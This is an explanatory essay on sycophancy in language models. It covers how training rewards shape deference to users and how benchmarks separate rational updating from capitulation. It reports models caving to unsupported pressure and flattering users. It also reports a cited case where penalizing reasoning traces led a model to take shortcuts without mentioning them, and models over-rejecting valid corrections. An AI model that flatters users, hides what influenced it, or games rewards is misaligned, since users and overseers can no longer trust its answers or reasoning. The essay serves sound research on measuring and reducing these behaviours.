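In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to reply the same way whether or not the prompt suggested an answer. This reduced biased reasoning by 86 percent on types of task not in the training data, and reduced the effect of biases the training hadn't targeted by 37 percent on average. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared this method with one that makes the model's internal activity match instead of its replies. The two methods reduced sycophancy about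 equally well.

The method doesn't need an answer key, because the model supplies its own targets. It also gives the user some of the benefit of solving first without a second run. If the training works, the model's agreement means it would have said B anyway.

Consistency training also teaches the model to keep its mistakes. If it answers B unaided, the training rewards it for still answering B when a student correctly suggests C. A model that is right 60 percent of the time stays at 60 percent even with users who are right 90 percent of the time. The training can also teach the model to ignore information that clarifies the question, such as a mention of Atlanta that shows which Georgia a user means.

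### What a reward for right answers teaches

A developer with an answer key could reward only the final answer, giving one point if it is right and none if it is wrong. This reward isn't neutral about users, although it seems to be.

Suppose every training question has four options and comes with a proposed answer. A fraction $q$ of the proposed answers are right, and the wrong ones are spread evenly over the three wrong options. The model's own work gives option $i$ a well-calibrated probability $p_i$. When the user proposes B, the chance that answering B earns the point is

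$$\frac{p_B\,q}{p_B\,q + (1-p_B)\frac{1-q}{3}}.$$

The chance for A has the same denominator, with $p_A\frac{1-q}{3}$ on top. B therefore pays better than A whenever

$$\frac{p_B}{p_A} \times \frac{3q}{1-q} > 1.$$

The best policy applies a likelihood ratio of $3q/(1-q)$. This is the formula for a user who is right a fraction $q$ of the time, except that $q$ is now the fraction of training examples in which the user is right. Whoever assembled the data has therefore set how much weight the model learns to give users' answers, perhaps without meaning to.

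| Proposed answers that are right in training | Likelihood ratio | Policy that earns the most |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Never give the proposed answer |
| 25% | 1 | Ignore the proposed answer |
| 50% | 3 | Give it unless another option is more than 3 times as likely on the model's own work |
| 90% | 27 | Give it unless another option is more than 27 times as likely |
| 100% | Infinite | Always give the proposed answer |

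The first row matters most in practice, because it is easy to build a dataset against sycophancy entirely from wrong suggestions. Training on such data rewards the model for ruling out whatever the user proposes, as well as for answering independently. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to the options in a question. If it follows the first row, it will give the most probable option unless the user proposes it, in which case it will give the second most probable. If users are right 60 percent of the time, the model's accuracy on such questions falls from 60 to about 27 percent.

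Real training may not go that far. On questions the model can solve reliably, ruling out the user's answer earns hardly more reward than ignoring it. If the developer keeps only questions the model already gets right, the two policies earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which one the model learns.

Errors in the other direction also do harm. If 70 percent of suggestions in training are right, the ratio is 7, and the model will adopt any answer the user proposes to that same question. That lowers its accuracy whenever real users are right less often than the model is on its own.

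No single value of $q$ suits every user, but the training data can link reliability to cues in the prompt. Suppose suggestions that come with "I checked the answer key" are right 90 percent of the time, and those that come with "just a guess" are right 30 percent of the time. The best policy then uses a ratio of 27 for the first kind and about 1.3 for the second. If the data has equal numbers of both and the model doesn't learn to distinguish them, it will use 4.5 for both. What the model learns will apply to real users only if the phrases are as reliable among them as they were in training, and they may not be, since anyone can type "I checked the answer key."

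What a model learns from suggestions also depends on which wrong answers they name. If wrong suggestions in training always name the most tempting wrong option instead of a random one, then when A is right and B is the tempting mistake, users say B with probability $1-q$ instead of $(1-q)/3$. A suggestion of B then favors B over A by a factor of only $q/(1-q)$. If half of the suggestions are right, this factor is 1 instead of 3. Wrong answers from real students would probably teach a model more useful habits than random letters, because students tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

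A reward for the final answer is the same whether the model solved the problem or copied the user's answer. If the developer also subtracts points for long traces, copying answers that are right 70 percent of the time can earn a higher average reward than writing long solutions that are right 75 percent of the time.

### Rewarding the right amount of movement

In the physics example, the student's answer of B justified raising the probability of B from 10 to 25 percent. A model that raises it to 40 percent gives the student's answer too much weight, but it still answers C, so a reward for right answers scores it the same as a model that stops at 25 percent.

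A developer can fix this by having the model state a probability $s$ that B is right. The model loses $(1-s)^2$ points if B is right and $s^2$ if it is wrong. If the true probability is $p$, the expected loss is

$$p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2 = (s-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The model can't change the last term, so it does best by stating $s = p$. When the warranted figure is 25 percent, the model loses an extra 0.0225 points on average by stating 40 percent and an extra 0.1225 by stating 60 percent. This scoring penalizes moving too little as well as too far.

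OpenAI's guidance suggests a rougher version. It ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Suppose a developer gave these 1, 0.6, 0, −0.4 and −2 points. A model would then earn the most by answering confidently when it is more than 80 percent likely to be right, hedging between 40 and 80 percent, and not answering below that. A user's agreement that justifiably raised the model from 70 to 85 percent would change its tone without changing its answer. (The numbers of points are made up, and different ones would move the thresholds.)

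Rewards like these teach proportionate updating only for the users in the training data. Atwell and colleagues, who developed BASIL, tried training models toward Bayes' rule itself by applying two standard methods to examples that favor agreement with the rule. BayesSFT uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies. BayesDPO uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Both substantially reduced the models' departures from the rule, especially when the prompts explicitly encouraged sycophancy.

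But a model can follow Bayes' rule and still give users' answers too much weight. Suppose it gives B a 10 percent chance and uses a likelihood ratio of 27 for the student's answer, when the true ratio is 3. Bayes' rule then gives 75 percent, but the true ratio would give 25 percent. Training therefore needs to combine Bayes' rule with data on how often users are right.

### Teaching models to resist pressure

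Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested whether training a model to resist users also makes it worse at accepting good corrections. They defined two ways for a model to change its answer. In "unsupported yielding", the model starts with a right answer and gives it up when the user objects without offering new information. In "rational updating", it starts with a wrong answer and corrects it after receiving evidence. The rates are

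$$R_{\text{yield}} = \frac{\text{right answers given up under pressure}}{\text{right first answers}}, \qquad R_{\text{update}} = \frac{\text{wrong answers corrected after evidence}}{\text{wrong first answers}}.$$

A good model has a low first rate and a high second one.

The pressure was a message that proposed a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" The evidence was a "reference note" supporting the right answer. In another version, the user presented the same text as their own opinion, starting with "I think". The questions came from four datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (facts about mostly obscure people and places), EX-FEVER (claims to judge true or false), and AQuA (algebra problems). For AQuA, the evidence was a human-written solution.

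Before extra training, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B gave up more than 70 percent of their right answers under pressure, Gemma-3-4B gave up half, and Qwen3-8B gave up 17 percent. With the reference note, the four models corrected an average of 54 to 64 percent of their wrong answers. For all four, the rate was 7 to 15 percentage points lower when the same text came as the user's opinion.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models with DPO on three sets of examples. The first rewarded keeping a right answer under pressure, the second rewarded correcting a wrong answer after evidence, and the third combined the two. The table shows how the rates changed for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points. The updating rates are for the reference note.

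| Dataset | Yielding, pressure examples only | Updating, pressure examples only | Yielding, both sets | Updating, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

The worst trade-off was on EX-FEVER. Training on pressure alone cut yielding by 32.9 points, but also cut useful updating by 53.7 points with the reference note and 48.9 points with the user's version. One reason may be that every claim in this dataset is either true or false. There is only one other answer to switch to, so a model that learns not to switch will also reject corrections. The training also lowered the accuracy of the model's first answers by 7.1 points, so the rates before and after don't cover exactly the same questions.

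Adding examples of good corrections to the training data removed most of the damage. On EX-FEVER, the model trained on both sets lost 6.5 points in resisting pressure but regained about 55 points in updating its answers. This suggests that much of the damage came from the choice of training examples, since a model trained only on unsupported objections is never rewarded for changing its mind.

Across the four models and four datasets, training on pressure alone reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations, but in 9 of those 12 at least one kind of updating got worse. Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA was one exception, with less yielding and more of both kinds of updating. Training on both sets improved all three rates in 9 of the 16 combinations.

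The four failures of pressure training were all with Qwen3-8B, which became more likely to yield on every dataset, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. EX-FEVER was the only dataset on which training on both sets improved all of the model's rates, and by no more than 1.5 points. Ma and colleagues call Qwen3-8B the hardest case because it rarely yielded to begin with. That left little room for improvement, but it doesn't explain why the model got worse.

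The training method may have contributed. After supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred replies, Qwen3's yielding fell by up to 6.8 points on three datasets but still rose by 10.8 points on AQuA.

The formula for four-option questions also explains a limit of the combined training. In these examples, the user's unsupported claims are never right and the reference notes always are, so the policy that earns the most reward is to reject every unsupported claim and accept every note. A model that did this would score perfectly on both rates, but it would then accept a false note or reject a user's correct guess. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test unreliable or conflicting evidence.

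All of the pressure also came in a second message, after the model had answered. A model can learn to resist that by keeping whatever answer is already in the conversation. This wouldn't help with the physics student, who suggests B before the model has answered. The experiments therefore don't show whether the same training would reduce the influence of an answer that comes with the question. They also cover only small open models, though Shapira and colleagues found a similar trade-off in current commercial models after adding instructions against sycophancy.

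### Can training separate the two?

Ma and colleagues looked inside the models for the cause of the trade-off. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to yielding and to updating, then compared the 50 most important neurons for each. The two sets shared 38 to 90 percent of their neurons, depending on the model and dataset, while two random sets of 50 would share less than 0.03 percent. The average changes in internal activity caused by pressure and by evidence also pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.40 to 0.84.

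They tried to separate the two by removing from each direction the part it shared with the other. If $v_y$ is the direction for yielding and $v_u$ the direction for updating, the corrected direction for yielding is

$$v_y^{\perp} = v_y - \frac{v_y \cdot v_u}{v_u \cdot v_u}\,v_u,$$

and the one for updating follows in the same way. The researchers then pushed the models' activity along these directions while they answered TruthfulQA questions. They tried 36 settings and counted a setting as selective if it improved both kinds of updating without increasing yielding. The correction raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10.

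The improvements were small. In the best setting for Llama-3.1-8B, yielding fell by 9.4 points and the two updating rates rose by 4.5 and 1.5 points. The test had only 120 questions, so these changes amount to about five, three and one questions, respectively. With 36 settings to choose from, some of the successes could be due to chance.

The combined training improved both behaviors in more than half of the combinations, so sharing neurons doesn't make a trade-off unavoidable. But the overlap suggests that a developer shouldn't assume training against one behavior will leave the other unchanged.

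### Whether to train the reasoning trace

A developer could also reward or penalize what the model writes in its trace. If the developer penalizes a line such as "The user says B, so I'll go with B," the model can avoid the penalty by leaving out the line and still choosing B.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a similar training run, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google cites this as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

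That result concerned shortcuts on tasks, not users' proposed answers, so the numbers may not carry over, but the incentive is the same. If training penalizes a model for admitting the user's influence, the model can avoid the penalty by inventing a physics argument for B. That would be a worse explanation for the student than "I went with your answer", because the argument would look like independent support.

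Consistency training carries a milder form of this risk when it includes the trace. The model learns to reproduce reasoning that it wrote before anyone proposed an answer, so the reasoning never mentions the user. That omission is accurate if the training stops the user's answer from influencing the model. When the answer still has an influence, the model has also learned to write as though no one had suggested it.

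It is probably safer to reward the final answer and the stated confidence, and not to score the trace. A developer can detect the user's influence by running each question with and without the proposed answer, and can use the results to adjust the training data. The model is then not penalized for admitting in the trace that it followed the user, so training is less likely to teach it to hide this.

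## How to test whether a model updates or capitulates

Running a question with and without the proposed answer shows how often a model changes its answer, but not whether it should have. Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that a single rate of changed answers combines corrections with capitulations.

A justified change can still lead to a wrong answer, so checking whether the new answers are correct doesn't separate updating from capitulation. If a source is right 90 percent of the time on questions like the earlier four-option one, the model should adopt whichever option the source names, even though that option will be wrong one time in ten. A test that marks those errors as capitulation penalizes the model for using a good source.

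Outcomes still matter over many cases because they show whether the model's confidence is calibrated, but a single outcome can't show whether the model was justified in changing its answer.

Users may find this standard unintuitive. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek et al., 2026) surveyed 299 American users, and most agreed that a model should keep a correct first answer when it encounters conflicting information. That preference is reasonable, but a model can't follow it as a rule because it doesn't know which of its answers are correct.

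### Setting up the comparison

A tester should first ask each question many times without suggesting an answer, because models change their answers even when no one suggests one. Huang and Zhang had eleven frontier models answer a question and then answer it again with no objection in between. On some arithmetic questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26 percent of its answers.

A single run can also miss capitulation. Gupta and colleagues note that if a model capitulates on 20 percent of runs, its most likely reply is still to keep its answer, so checking only that reply would show no capitulation. They ran each version of each question 20 times. Some doubt remains even then, since a model that gives the same answer 21 times in a row could still have a 13 percent chance of giving a different one.

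Let $r_i$ be the share of runs on question $i$ in which the model gives the proposed answer after the user proposes it, and $b_i$ the share in which it gives that answer unprompted. The effect of the suggestion over $N$ questions is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i - b_i).$$

If the model answers B in 12 percent of unaided runs and 30 percent of runs with the suggestion, the effect is 18 points.

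The model also needs room to reason. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after every answer and varied how much they could write in reply. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3 percent of its wrong answers and gave up 8.4 percent of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2 percent and gave up 13.6 percent. If a model starts out right a fraction $a$ of the time, corrects a fraction $c$ of its wrong answers and gives up a fraction $k$ of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

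$$(1-a)c - ak.$$

For Qwen3-4B, with $a = 0.66$, that was a gain of 5.7 points with long replies and a slight loss with short ones. But the models gave their first answers without reasoning, and Lee didn't include a neutral request to answer again, so much of the gain may come from the chance to think rather than the challenge.

The suggestions in a test should include both right and wrong answers, and some should agree with the model's unaided answer. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) defines a good model as one whose answers stay the same under unsupported claims of authority and change when the evidence changes. The second condition doesn't specify the direction of the change, so agreement is worth testing to find models that respond to advice in the wrong direction. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a small DeepSeek model changed its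 answer more often when advice agreed with it (47.2 percent of the time) than when advice disagreed (33.7 percent). The first condition is too strict, because it rules out even the small update that a usually reliable user justifies.

The wording of the suggestion affects which models look sycophantic. Huang and Zhang tested models on 240 short moral stories, with the user either asserting the opposite verdict or only disputing the model's verdict. The models' rankings under the two conditions were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. GPT-5 mini moved 38.1 points when the user stated a fairly confident opinion and 4.7 points when the user mildly disputed its answer. A model that keeps its answer when a user questions it may therefore still change it when the user proposes a different one.

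Next, the test should compare bare assertions with evidence, as Ma and colleagues did when they measured separate rates for yielding and updating. Unlike their test, it should include some false or irrelevant evidence. The user and a third party should make the same claims in the same words, so that only the speaker differs.

Finally, the tester can tell the model how reliable the source is. On the earlier four-option question, for example, if a source that is right 90 percent of the time names B, the model should raise its probability of B from 20 to 87 percent. It is a good sign if the model adopts the source's answer more often when the source is more reliable, but the model could still be too easy or too hard to move at every level of reliability.

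*Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) also tests whether a model switches answers at the right level of source reliability. Each question has two possible answers, and a source with stated reliability $r$ contradicts the model. If the model is $p$ sure of its own answer, it should switch only when $r > p$. When the source is right 75 percent of the time, a model that is 70 percent sure should switch and one that is 80 percent sure should not, so a model can't pass by treating "75 percent" the same way every time. Qwen2.5-7B made the right choice 64 percent of the time. Preference training on such cases raised this to 84 percent, though the model still required about 10 points more reliability than it should have. The method works because the clues in each question determine what $p$ should be. Real questions don't come with that figure, and users seldom know their own $r$.

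### Separating discrimination from reluctance

Once a test has adoption rates for right and wrong suggestions, signal-detection theory can combine them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies this theory to models deciding when to act. Here, let $H$ be the rate at which a model adopts right suggestions and $F$ the rate at which it adopts wrong ones. With $z$ as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

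$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The number $d'$ measures how well the model separates right suggestions from wrong ones, and $c$ measures how reluctant it is to adopt any suggestion. The table compares three invented models.

| Model | Adopts right suggestions | Adopts wrong suggestions | Discrimination ($d'$) | Reluctance ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
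| Y | 95% | 60% | 1.39 | −0.95 |
| Z | 30% | 5% | 1.12 | 1.08 |

Z discriminates worst between right and wrong suggestions, but a test that used only wrong suggestions would rank it first because it adopts the fewest of them. If each model kept its $d'$ but had no bias toward adopting or rejecting suggestions, X would still adopt 80 percent of right suggestions and 20 percent of wrong ones, compared with 76 and 24 percent for Y and 71 and 29 percent for Z.

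Small samples can make this ranking unreliable. If Z's 5 percent comes from 100 questions, two fewer adoptions would raise its $d'$ to 1.36, nearly equal to Y's.

More seriously, the two rates usually come from different questions. Testers propose wrong answers on questions the model got right and right answers on questions it got wrong. The model was probably less confident on the questions it got wrong, and that alone may explain why it adopts more right suggestions than wrong ones.

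*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) provides two useful terms. The "gap" is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested answer, measured before the suggestion is made. The "push" is how much the suggestion reduces that difference. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

Suppose every suggestion gives the same push of 2, whether it is right or wrong. If the gap is below 2 on 80 percent of the questions the model got wrong and 20 percent of those it got right, the model will have the same adoption rates as X and a $d'$ of 1.68. It would be using its own doubts sensibly without judging the suggestions at all.

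A model's initial confidence strongly affects how far an opinion moves it. In Huang and Zhang's moral stories, a fairly confident opinion moved models about 40 points more when their own unaided answers had been divided than when all 21 had agreed. An unsure model should move more, so this isn't a fault in itself. But two tests of the same model can give very different scores if one contains more questions the model is unsure about.

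Testers can limit the comparison of right and wrong suggestions to questions with similar gaps between how likely the model initially found its own answer and how likely it found the suggested one. They can also test both kinds of suggestion on the same question. If the model wrongly answers A when the truth is C, the user can propose C in half the runs and D in the other half, provided the model initially found C and D about equally likely. For a reasoning model, testers can roughly estimate the gap from how often it gives each answer without a suggestion.

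### How BASIL measures belief changes

Atwell and colleagues' framework, BASIL, doesn't require a known right answer. They asked models for probabilities on three kinds of question: how an unfinished conversation would end, whether an action in a short story was moral, and whether a behavior was socially acceptable. Each question came with a piece of evidence, such as the country where the behavior took place or a scenario written by another model.

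The model gives its probability for an outcome under three conditions. In the "abstract" condition, it gets the evidence and nobody's opinion. In the "third-party" condition, a person with a common first name believes the outcome will happen or is true. In the "user" condition, "I" replaces the name. BASIL then measures the change in log odds. The user's effect beyond the third party's is

$$\log\frac{P_{\text{user}}}{1-P_{\text{user}}} - \log\frac{P_{\text{third}}}{1-P_{\text{third}}}.$$

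A model that says 65 percent when Maria believes something and 75 percent when the user does scores 0.48.

The second measure, Bayesian error, compares the model's estimate with what Bayes' rule implies from its other answers. The model states its probability for the outcome $X$ without the evidence $E$, and how likely $E$ would be with and without $X$. Its estimate after seeing $E$ should then be

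$$P^* = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \neg X)\,(1-P(X))}.$$

With a starting probability of 50 percent and likelihoods of 80 and 40 percent, $P^*$ is 67 percent. BASIL computes the root mean square distance from $P^*$ across all questions and checks whether it grows when the user gives an opinion.

The table gives the results when models stated each probability once. The first two columns are changes in log odds. The other columns show how the user's opinion changed Bayesian error compared with the abstract condition, on a scale where 0.1 is 10 percentage points.

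| Model | Third party's effect | User's further effect | Error, all cases | Error where the model had updated too much | Error where it had updated too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | +1.16 | +0.059 | +0.072 | −0.200 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 | +0.037 | +0.213 | −0.087 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 | −0.032 | +0.081 | −0.355 |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.18 | +0.20 | +0.016 | +0.068 | −0.168 |
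| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 | −0.012 | +0.097 | −0.104 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.004 | +0.032 | −0.091 |

All six models moved further for the user than for the named third party, although the difference was small for GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Overall error rose significantly only for the two Llama models.

BASIL's most surprising result, shown in the last column, is that a user's opinion can make a model more consistent with Bayes' rule. Suppose the evidence justifies a probability of 67 percent and the model estimates 60. If the user's opinion moves the estimate to 65, the error falls from 7 points to 2, even though the model moved for a bad reason. Atwell and colleagues call this a "compensatory distortion".

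Part of the pattern follows from how the cases were sorted. The analysis covers estimates that were already too high or too low before the user's opinion raised them. Raising an estimate that is too high always increases the error. Raising one that is too low could have overshot, so the drop in error for all six models is more informative. A low overall error can also hide two faults that cancel out, as Mistral's results suggest, so a test should report both measures.

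### What BASIL takes for granted

BASIL relies on models' stated probabilities, which were poor forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, while the models' starting probabilities scored 0.296. Atwell and colleagues reply that beliefs can be wrong and still change consistently, and that when a user sees a model go from 70 to 95 percent without new evidence, the problem is real whatever is happening inside the model.

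That reply is fair, but the stated numbers also depend on how one asks for them. Atwell and colleagues also asked models how many times out of ten they would say the outcome was true. With this question, the total effect of the user's opinion on Llama 3.2 1B changed from +1.16 to −0.80, which would mean the model moved away from the user's opinion. They set this method aside because its answers were the least consistent. Still, a measure whose sign depends on the phrasing is weak evidence about that model. The effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed positive, at 0.15 with the direct question and 0.28 with the out-of-ten question.

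The prompts also differ in how they present the evidence. In the abstract version, the model must suppose that the evidence is true. In the main versions with an opinion, someone believes the outcome "because" of the evidence, so the model has only that person's word that the evidence is true. A model that treats the person as unreliable should update less. This affects comparisons with the abstract condition but not the comparison between the user and the third party, because both make the same claim.

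The target $P^*$ also leaves out the person's opinion, even though Atwell and colleagues start from the premise that an opinion is evidence. This omission does little harm unless the opinion draws on something that isn't in the prompt.

Whether a model should weigh the user's view the same as an unnamed acquaintance's also depends on what each could know. Neither has an advantage in judging a stranger's conversation or a made-up story, so any extra movement toward the user is suspicious. A patient describing their own symptoms, or a doctor who has examined the patient, does have an advantage. The third party is also an imperfect control, because someone who mentions only that Maria believes B may be hinting that they agree, as Atwell and colleagues acknowledge. This could make the user's extra influence look smaller than it is. A cleaner comparison would give both people the same record,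 such as 70 percent right on similar questions, and check whether the model still moves further toward the user's answer.

### What other benchmarks score, and what they miss

Several benchmarks now report separate scores for accepting corrections and for being misled, but the problem of unequal confidence affects them too. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), which tests models on audio, chooses the suggestion based on the model's first answer, so a model that starts out right gets a wrong suggestion. *Flattery in Motion* (2025) did something similar for video and found that larger models accepted fewer valid corrections. It calls them "stubborn" and suggests they are more confident. If so, the information they had may justify some of that stubbornness. The errors a stronger model still makes may also be ones it finds especially convincing.

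A test can at least leave out questions that a model can't solve. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct student solutions to engineering problems, along with a student's insistence that the work was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed 98.5 percent of the solutions, GPT-6 Astra 96.5 percent and GLM-5.3-Flash 46.5 percent. The commercial models still rejected the correct solution 12.4 percent of the time on problems they had solved themselves. These rejections are better grounds for suspecting capitulation, because the models had shown that they could find the answer. But a model that approved all student work would get a perfect score on this part of the benchmark, so the score needs to be read alongside the benchmark's test of error detection.

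The reverse test, in which the user corrects a wrong answer, has the same weakness. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), users gave models the right answer after a mistake but added "I am not sure". Models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27 to 47 percent of these corrections. That looks like overcorrection, though the hesitant suggestions gave them little reason to change their answers.

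Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether models tell good sources from bad ones when nobody states a reliability figure. They asked 13 models for numbers, such as a country's teacher-to-pupil ratio, then attributed a different number to one of 132 real news sites. The models were close to chance at shifting their answers more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones, and a site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability. Larger and newer models were no better at this. The study doesn't include claims from users, and its newest model was GPT-5. Its separate measure of "truth discernment" also depends on outcomes, since a model scores higher for shifting when the claim is closer to the truth than its first answer.

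Most of these tests reduce the reply to a letter, a number or a verdict, but in an open-ended reply a model can move toward the user without changing its answer, for example by softening "this won't work" to "this might be difficult". *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures this movement by having other models read each prompt and reply and estimate how much confidence each expresses in a claim. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log odds against the user's.

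In conversation, current flagship models' scores ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. At a score of 28, a user going from 10 to 90 percent confidence would shift the reply by about as much as a change from 35 to 65 percent. When users assigned a task that took the claim for granted, every model deferred more, and Claude Fable 5's score rose to 19. Botas and colleagues removed prompts that contained new evidence, so the score is a good measure of how much users sway a model without it. The score doesn't measure whether a model accepts good evidence, and a model that never changed its answer would score 0.

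Long conversations are even harder to test, because the model's earlier replies, the user's objections and any new evidence all accumulate. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) partly addresses this by measuring harmful and helpful revisions in multi-turn coding sessions, where running the program can often show who was right.

A longer test should also include plain repetition. A user who writes "I think it's B" five times has usually supplied only one piece of evidence. If that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the model counts it as new each time, the model will end up using a ratio of 243.
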